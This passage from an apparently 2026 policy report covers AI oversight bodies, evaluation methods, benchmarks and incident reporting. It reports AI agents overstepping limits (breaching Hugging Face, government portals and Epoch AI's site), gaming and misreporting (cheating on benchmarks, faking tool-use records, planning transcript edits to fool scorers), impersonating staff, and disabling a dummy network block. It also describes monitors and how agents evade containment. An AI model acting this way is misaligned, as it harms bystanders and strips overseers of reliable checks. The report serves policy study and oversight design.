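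The public also learns less from the centre than it did. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on what leading models can do. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped. The centre's web page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt wasn't complete.

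In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told Associated Press that political appointees might soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and the president might get excellent advice from a centre whose conclusions nobody outside can check.

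Evaluation methods have also been slow to develop. In February 2025 the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the first test from the partnership, DualChem, appeared twenty months later, on 28 October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts had to write and review the questions, and Scale kept them private so that developers couldn't train models on them. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

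Congress may give the centre a firmer mandate. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that in late November Obernolte hoped to pass legislation before Democrats take over the House on 3 January, and that the text would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That would be ten times the present budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money in separate spending bills.

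Developers are not currently required to submit their models for review. An order that Trump signed on 2 June set up voluntary government access for up to 30 days before developers share a model with other trusted partners, and it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. A bipartisan bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory and assign them to the National Security Agency. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to complete a review, or 60 with an extension, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed the deadline. Staffing would therefore be crucial, because an agency with too few testers could have full legal access to a dangerous model and still not finish the review in time to stop its release.

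### Europe's law and its late standards

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It contained nothing specific about general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added rules for the models behind such products. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in November 2023, partly to protect their own developers, but negotiators reached a deal in December.

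The first draft was written too early to name what would soon matter most, an example of the problem Collingridge described. Starting early still helped, because lawmakers had a bill they could amend. Congress was in a similar position in 1938, when it changed its pending drug bill in response to the elixir deaths.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its parts were due to apply in stages.

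| Part of the Act | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | The standards bodies missed the date |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2025 | Published July 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 | On time |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | On time |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
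| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 |

The standards are late partly because of how Europe writes them. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, among other things, but leaves the technical detail to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act's text was final. Committees of experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned, then had to reach consensus on questions that researchers dispute, such as how to measure robustness.

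In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, arguing mainly that companies had no standards to follow. Civil-society groups suspected industry lobbying. The amendment took effect in late July 2026, days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. Postponement was reasonable if companies couldn't tell what the law required, but it also means that delays in the standards committees help anyone who benefits from a later deadline.

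For general-purpose models, the Commission instead had independent experts draft a code of practice, which took about ten months and drew comments from roughly a thousand participants. Developers may sign it or show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code is less detailed than a full technical standard, but it was ready before the duties began.

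Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained these powers more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office exercises them. The office opened in 2024 with a plan for about 140 staff, and only one of its original five units dealt with AI safety. It began investigating OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face within three months of getting the powers. If the same attack had happened a year earlier, the office could not have fined anyone under these rules.

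### A promise in Washington

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

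In the invoice case, this arrangement might well have helped. An auditor who read the logs would have found that an engineering team had switched off the monitor. But the company would have hired that auditor, and the finding would have gone to the company's directors. None of the four layers sends it to a public body. The Accord says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

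President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Signatories may still face some legal pressure. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and is already investigating several AI developers, so a signatory that advertised its compliance while ignoring the Accord would risk FTC action.

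The Accord at first had no dates. Officials announced some when they met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. So the auditors may start work before the standards they audit against are settled. A federal task force set up in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

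### A regulator planned in Australia

The Australian government wants binding rules after an OpenAI agent breached a government health statistics portal. On 10 November ministers announced that frontier developers operating in Australia would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. According to iTnews, the ministers promised a "new targeted regulator" that could impose "significant penalties".

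Australia already had some of the parts. It joined an international network of AI safety institutes in May 2024 but did not announce its own institute until November 2025. Under the plan, that institute would give the regulator technical help. A parliamentary committee was also studying AI when the breach became public, and sent the prime minister a letter with early advice on 12 October. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that all six announced duties match recommendations in that letter. This fits Kingdon's account of a policy window.

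The announcement contained no draft bill, starting date or definition of a frontier developer. The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, later filled in some of the design. It proposes embedded evaluators, as Amodei had proposed, and more money for the institute. Companies that train their models abroad could satisfy the rules through testing by other countries' institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That matters because the leading developers train most of their models outside Australia, where Australian inspectors can't enter freely.

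As of 2 December the recommendations had changed no law. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing ABC News, reported in October that the government aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year and expected Parliament to pass it in early 2027. The regulator would then still have to hire staff and write its rules. It is also uncertain whether heavy penalties, its main threat, would work, since a developer facing them could withdraw from Australia's fairly small market.

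### Public bodies that shrink or end

A public body can also lose the parts it has. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, on President Biden's orders, to investigate major computer break-ins and publish the lessons. Its fifteen members came from government and private companies. The board had no power to compel testimony, but in its third report, in 2024, it found that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from reading senior American officials' email, and it called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft accepted the findings and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

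In January 2025, on the new administration's first day, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The board never finished its investigation of how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone companies. Congress had not written the board into law, so the department could dismiss its members with a memo. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eighteen months later, the United States had no working board of this kind, and OpenAI itself invited the outside investigators.

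House Republicans introduced a bill in November 2026 that would create a similar body by law, the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, but would have no power to regulate. A majority of its members would have to vote to open each investigation. Because it would be established by statute, the new board could not be dismissed by memo, but Congress could still leave it unfunded.

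A lapse in funding nearly ended a much older service. Since 1999 the non-profit MITRE has run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Security teams around the world use the numbers to be sure they are talking about the same flaw. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its federal contract to run the list would expire the next day. The government extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment.

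The list was at risk because a single agency paid for it and had let the contract run almost to its end, though nobody had argued that it was useless. Dependence on one funder had made the NIH guidelines easy to enforce, since researchers needed the grants, but here it meant that one late signature could have disrupted a service used in almost every country. Within a day, some members of the CVE programme's board announced a foundation to broaden the list's funding.

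## Whether more capable AI makes evaluation easier

DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with the American testing centre, needed experts to write and review 600 questions. A model that is good at chemistry could draft such questions in an afternoon, and another model could check them. If the main limit on evaluation is a shortage of skilled labour, each new model eases it, and a centre with $10 million a year might do work that now costs far more. This is a better argument for the sufficiency claim than the one about superhuman cooperation, because it applies to models that already exist. But more capable models are also harder to test, so the argument works only if their usefulness for evaluation grows faster than the difficulty of testing them.

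### How an evaluation is made

Evaluators begin with a threat, a specific account of how a system could do harm. For the hospital's invoice agent, the threat is that it uses a password nobody gave it. The evaluators then build a task in which this could happen, such as a simulated hospital with mismatched invoices and an old password somewhere in the email.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. An evaluator who skips it may mistake a bad set-up for a weak model. METR (2024) advised developers to give a model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, as well as the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of long tasks. METR called this advice informed guesswork, but elicitation can have a large effect on scores. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives an example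 from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a model from early 2025, solved over 32% of the problems, while Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, got 11% with its own scaffolding.

Scoring is harder for agents than for exam questions. The invoice agent could match every invoice correctly but read the supplier's private files along the way. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) points out that an agent can also look safe because it failed at its task and so leaked nothing. It recommends measuring capability and safety separately and examining the whole run. The record of a run, called a transcript, contains the instructions, the model's reasoning and every tool it used. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that the UK AI Security Institute increasingly studies transcripts as well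 as success rates, partly to avoid false claims about what a model can do.

Finally, evaluators have to infer a risk from the scores. Suppose the invoice agent never uses the stray password in n independent runs. A common rule of thumb puts the true rate, with 95% confidence, below

3 / n

After 300 clean runs, the break-in rate could still be as high as 1%. If hospitals gave the agent 100,000 such jobs a month, that result would be consistent with 1,000 break-ins a month. With 300,000 clean runs, the upper limit falls to one a month. AI can make the extra runs affordable, but the calculation holds only if the tests resemble the real jobs, and adding runs doesn't make a test more realistic.

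### AI systems as evaluators

A good general argument for the hopeful view is that checking work is often easier than doing it. A program that checks the invoice agent's transcript for unauthorised logins doesn't need to be able to reconcile the invoices.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) tested whether an AI investigator could identify a hidden goal that researchers had trained a model to pursue and to deny having. The investigator could question the model and use tools that examine its internal workings. Single investigations succeeded 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Those auditors ran on models that are now more than a year old, so current ones may do better. The researchers could check the answers only because they had planted the goal. With an ordinary model, they wouldn't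 know whether there was a hidden goal to find, and an auditor that found nothing may have missed one.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (2026) went further and ran their own research projects. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a gap that a method recovered:

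(result − weak model's performance) / (best possible result − weak model's performance)

Human researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap in a week. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its own production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated, including one that noticed the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and bypassed the weak teacher. The agents worked fast because people had given them a clear score to raise, but people then had to check whether the score was still a valid measure, so automating the research created more work for evaluators.

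AI reviewers already read far more than people could. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor, running on GPT-5.4, that reads the records of its internal coding agents. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that the monitor had read tens of millions of these records in five months. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and none raised the most serious alert. Those figures don't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI later tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model had, without good reason, explored other running machines and tried to enter some that belonged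 to other employees.

The replay tested the safeguards on kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. The monitor also has to be running to catch failures, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face lacked the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

OpenAI began its largest review after its agents' other activities on outside systems came to light. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company had informed more than 100 organisations and was going through about 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months. If only a thousandth of that data is text, it would still fill about 17 billion pages, and one person reading a page a minute during working hours would need roughly 140,000 years to finish. Without AI assistance, OpenAI could only have sampled it.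 But the count of 100 organisations includes only what the review had found so far. OpenAI could estimate how much the review misses by planting known break-ins in the logs and checking how many the AI reviewer flags.

Reviewers also need transcripts they can trust. While trying to deceive the scorer, the agents in the Hugging Face attack researched ways to edit or delete their transcripts, and METR found that they had built a working prototype for faking the record of which tools they had used. If agents can alter the evidence, a more capable reviewer doesn't solve the problem, because it would still be reading the altered version. Developers can store the logs where agents can't reach them, but that depends on the developer's security, and OpenAI's agents had already taken over one of the company's internal servers.

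### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure agents' progress on one scale is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes a skilled person, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the human working time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a horizon of 16 hours and β of 1 would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

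This method works well while the collection has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the model's time horizon. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take at least 16 hours. If a model passes three of those five, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. METR therefore considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and current models have reached that level.

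When a model's horizon is longer than almost all of METR's tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model completes 95% of eight-hour tasks and the collection has almost nothing longer. If β, the steepness of the curve, is 1, the formula gives a horizon of 152 hours, but if β is 2, it gives 35 hours. The data can't show which value is right, because the two curves differ most on longer tasks, which METR mostly lacks.

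Cheating makes the problem worse. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the figure, perhaps unfairly, since the model might have completed the task without cheating, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to around a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

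METR could write longer tasks with AI's help, but timing human experts on them for comparison would take a lot of work. Fifty new tasks of 40 hours each, with three experts attempting each one, would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one person. For the same number of tasks, the time needed for a fair comparison doubles every time the horizon doubles. METR could estimate how long the tasks take people instead of timing them, but the scale would then depend partly on guesses about work that nobody had done.

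### Faulty benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets people compare models. Even benchmarks written by experts can contain many mistakes. When Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, it corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the four main tiers, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores went up but their order stayed broadly similar, so the faulty version was still a reasonable guide to which model was better at mathematics. It would have been a poor basis for a rule that required extra safeguards above a fixed score, because the errors could have put a model below that score when it should have been above it.

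Other faults let a model score without doing the work. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. NIST found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes went online, downloaded a newer version of the program and read how someone else had fixed the bug. This would be sensible for a working programmer, but it means the test no longer measures whether the model can fix the bug itself. Awesome Agents' *Benchmarks broken, AI finds zero-days at scale* reports that researchers at Berkeley got near-perfect scores on eight major agent benchmarks without solving a single task, and that a Stanford study found leading models scored 70–80% on visual tests without seeing the images.

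A better model finds such shortcuts more often, so an unchanged benchmark can become less informative as models improve. Evaluators also can't assume that a model will behave as well in ordinary use as it does in a test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

Capable models can help repair this damage. The UK AI Security Institute's public collection of evaluations, Inspect Evals, includes instructions for AI agents that review evaluation code. The institute says the agents can check the entire collection for one kind of quality problem or compare a new submission with "agent-checkable standards". This should catch many ordinary errors. But somebody who understands the threat has to judge whether a chemistry question measures anything a weapon-maker would need.

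### Tests that caused incidents

According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI argues that tests are more useful when they match the environments and long working periods of real use. But this realism adds risk, because an agent with access to the live internet can do real damage during a test.

The Israeli security firm Irregular tests models' hacking abilities for several frontier developers. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) identifies it as the operator of the test environments behind Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures and one of OpenAI's. Irregular also ran the May test in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. According to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found working credentials in a public repository in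 the other two. Google said the model treated the websites as within the scope of the test and that it stopped hacking in all three cases. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes another model that went to a site with a name similar to its target's and found publicly posted credentials.

These failures reflect flaws in the test set-up as much as in the models. An agent told to break into a company can attack the wrong one without bad intentions if it is mistakenly given access to the real internet. Irregular has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems, and it called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during pre-release tests. A contractor with many clients can spread good methods quickly, but here one firm's misconfiguration affected four developers.

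The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent in one of the institute's tests that faked identities as it tried to plant malware. The institute said that the attempts failed, that it found no harm outside the test and that no model had escaped its sandbox. According to LobsterBlog, the institute allowed the access because earlier, less capable models had not abused it. Their good behaviour is weak evidence that a new model is safe when the test is meant to find out what that model can do.

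Tests that have nothing to do with hacking can cause trouble too. On 17 June 2026, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one failed attempt to exploit its database. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this from public web records for the research group Transluce in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. Antena 3's *Agenți AI scăpați de sub control au încercat să spargă site-uri guvernamentale* reports that the data on the site matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for finding obscure information online. The agents were apparently looking for school statistics, and the researchers inferred that nobody had asked them to hack anything.

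In another case, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were allowed to read the web but not write to it, yet they found a way to post on a little-used German-language wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts, which agents used to share answers to a timed search task. The investigators don't know whether the task was a test or part of training. If it was a test, it not only led to an incident but also produced a worthless score, because it no longer measured what one agent could find by itself.

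In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would break rules when their task was impossible. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the company asked 80 agents for the answers to ten FrontierMath problems that didn't exist. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

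According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private test logs on 20 October. Epoch noticed and opened a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy. Trajectory discovered the activity when it read the transcripts, and it warned Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site.

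On 23 October some agents recognised that the site they were using was a copy, worked out the real site's address and connected to it directly. Trajectory blocked the address, and an agent found another. When Trajectory blocked direct connections, an agent fetched public pages through an outside web-reading service. Epoch agreed to further runs from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access, and the agents made over 65,000 more requests. Trajectory also ran agents with no network and a dummy control that appeared to block the connection. The agents disabled the control in all three complete runs.

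Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms three events and says the agents obtained no private data. Epoch relied on Trajectory to identify the model. Trajectory says it never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but admits it should have asked Epoch's permission first and used more safeguards. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

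That advice protects bystanders but makes tests less realistic, and the agents had already shown that they could tell a copy from the original. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. A company planning a dangerous test therefore needs more preparation than it did two years ago, including a sealed copy of the outside world, someone to monitor the test as it runs, and permission from anyone the agents might reach.

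### Access and thresholds

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that better AI can't make up for missing data. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits to run AI models, so computing power was not the main limit. OpenAI at first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but they came back twice, once to ask how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them and once because their transcripts were incomplete. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set, which METR believes greatly improved the report. Better AI models could have read the first set faster, but it would still have been incomplete.

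People also have to agree on what a result means. At least eight countries, including Kenya, Japan and the United Kingdom, joined the European Commission in an exercise to align how they test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the third of its kind. AI can run the same test in every country overnight, but officials still have to decide whether to accept one another's results and what score should stop a release.

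So the sufficiency claim is right about much of the labour. AI already helps evaluators write tasks, run them and read transcripts faster, and it can suggest threats to consider and better set-ups. In the invoice agent case, an AI evaluator could have written a thousand versions of the simulated hospital in a day, many of them with a password left where the agent could find it. But it would not have learned that engineers had switched off the monitor unless the developer gave it access to the logs. It also couldn't have settled how many unauthorised logins in 100,000 jobs are too many. The hospital, the developer and the suppliers whose records the agent might change would need to decide that.

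## How incidents are reported and shared

A complaint like the one from the hospital's supplier helps other developers and evaluators only if it reaches people outside the hospital and the agent's developer. People most often recommend aviation's reporting system as a model for AI, but railways and hospitals have tried similar systems and benefited much less.

### A report's path through the aviation system

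On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded that the crew had descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was allowed (*Aircraft Accident Report, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia*, 1975). Their chart showed the height limits poorly, and they had misunderstood the controller's clearance.

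The investigators also found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) recounts that the United pilots reported the incident to their company, which warned its other pilots and told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But nobody had a dependable way to warn other airlines.

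The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Pilots who used it would have been admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so within months the FAA arranged for the reports to go to NASA, which does aviation research but doesn't regulate airlines. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, descends too early, climbs away in time and reports the mistake on an ASRS form. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA won't use the report against the pilot. Even if it learns of the mistake from another source, it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided the pilot sent the report within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. The mistake must also have been accidental, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and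 must not show that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. Most analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and one may telephone the pilot to clear up a detail. They remove everything that could identify the people involved, return the report's identification strip to the pilot as proof of filing, and destroy the original. The most useful reports go into a public database. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

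If the analysts see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, but NASA can't order anyone to act on it. One alert in 2023 led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed aircraft circling a navigation beacon in different directions, and the FAA arranged a correction. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 8,800 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports.

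Voluntary reports can't show how often a mistake happens, because only some pilots file them. Each one also relies on one person's memory. American aviation therefore has two other sources of information. Airlines must report accidents and some serious incidents, and filing with ASRS doesn't release anyone from that duty. The NTSB then investigates the worst cases, with access to wreckage, recordings and company files. It has no power to punish or regulate, which makes airlines more willing to cooperate. Its investigators discovered the United crew's escape.

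### Railways and hospitals

The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS closely and hired NASA to run its version. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it didn't work. Having a neutral host was evidently not enough to persuade most railroads to join. Railroad workers can take part only if their railroad has signed up, whereas any pilot can report to ASRS without the airline's approval.

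Hospitals have had internal reporting systems for decades. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found that these systems recorded about 14% of harmful events among Medicare patients, according to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. A later HHS OIG review, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals missed about half, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. It also found that hospitals investigated few of the events they did record and made improvements after even fewer.

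Staff who report an incident and hear nothing back have little reason to report another. A review of research on the English health service, *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, cites a survey of staff who had filed reports. Only 28% had heard what was done about their reports, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again. In many hospitals, managers read the reports, so a nurse who describes a mistake is telling the people who decide on promotions. *Pathway to Excellence Designation, Nurse Work Environment, and Hospital Quality and Safety* lists this among the reasons staff don't report, and notes that health care has often put collecting reports ahead of learning from them.

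### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, health care, nuclear power and pesticides. It describes any reporting system by seven design choices. The table applies these to ASRS and to SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law.

| Choice | Main options | ASRS | SB 53 |
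|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, staff, users or victims, to a regulator or another body | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Developers and the public, to the state emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
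| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or penalties | Alerts and a public database | Yearly anonymised summary |

The purpose of an incident reporting system affects most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people report less when they expect a fine for what they report. Industries that want both usually run separate systems, as aviation does.

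Reporting systems built for learning need to include near misses, because they are much more common than harmful incidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm. Wei and Heim also found that vague rules encourage evasion. When their regulator asked American carmakers for documents on safety defects, the companies denied that the faults it was investigating were related to safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for those same faults.

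### Why companies keep quiet

A pilot who reports a mistake gains some immunity and loses almost nothing, but a company that reports one may give evidence to people who want to sue it and lose customers to its competitors, who also get the lesson for free. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled this version of Olson's collective action problem. In their model, sharing lets each company reach a given level of security for less money, but unless something rewards it, companies break their agreement to share and all spend too little on security.

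A legal duty to report can deter developers from hiding incidents if the fine is large enough. If a report would cost a developer $3 million in legal fees and lost sales, and the authorities discover one in five unreported incidents, the fine would have to exceed $15 million for hiding an incident to cost more on average than reporting it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer caught hiding an incident could also lose customers' trust, which could cost it far more than the fine but is harder to predict.

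There is some evidence that reporting duties work. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. The laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key.

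### From event to lesson

An incident teaches other companies something only if it passes through several steps. Someone has to detect it, it has to fall within the reporting rules, the company has to report it, someone has to investigate, and the findings have to reach others. If each probability below applies to the incidents that passed the step before, then

lessons = incidents × P(detected) × P(reportable) × P(reported) × P(investigated) × P(shared)

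With invented but not extreme figures, 100 incidents give

100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 3 lessons

None of the five figures looks disastrous by itself. A regulator that raised compliance from 0.8 to 1 would still get fewer than four lessons, but one that doubled the share of reports that someone investigates would get six.

Hospitals recorded about half of harmful events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, in a sample of 94 recorded events, hospitals were required to report 15 to an outside body and reported 5 of those. They reported another 7 voluntarily. Together, these shares imply that about 6 of every 100 harmful events were reported outside the hospital, whether or not they were then investigated.

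The steps also affect one another. In the invented example, 24 reports arrive and investigators examine 6. If lawmakers made every detected incident reportable, 48 reports would arrive, but investigators could still examine only 6. The number of lessons wouldn't rise unless investigators used the larger set of reports to choose better cases. Wider reporting rules therefore need more investigators.

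After the attack on Hugging Face, GovAI made seven recommendations for reporting AI incidents, which between them cover the whole chain.

| Step | Invented share | GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 0.6 | Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer |
| Reportable | 0.5 | Include near misses; include training, evaluation and internal use |
| Reported | 0.8 | Try out legal protection for early, candid reports |
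| Investigated | 0.25 | Require independent investigation of serious cases; specify what data developers must keep |
| Shared | 0.5 | Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons |

### Incidents found months later

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Some of the files it reached were not public. OpenAI found the breach in August, during a review of old records prompted by the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI acknowledged the company should have been "a lot faster".

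Anthropic has had similar delays. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The public learned of them in October. In another test, on 18 July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed 72 days later and told the police in early October.

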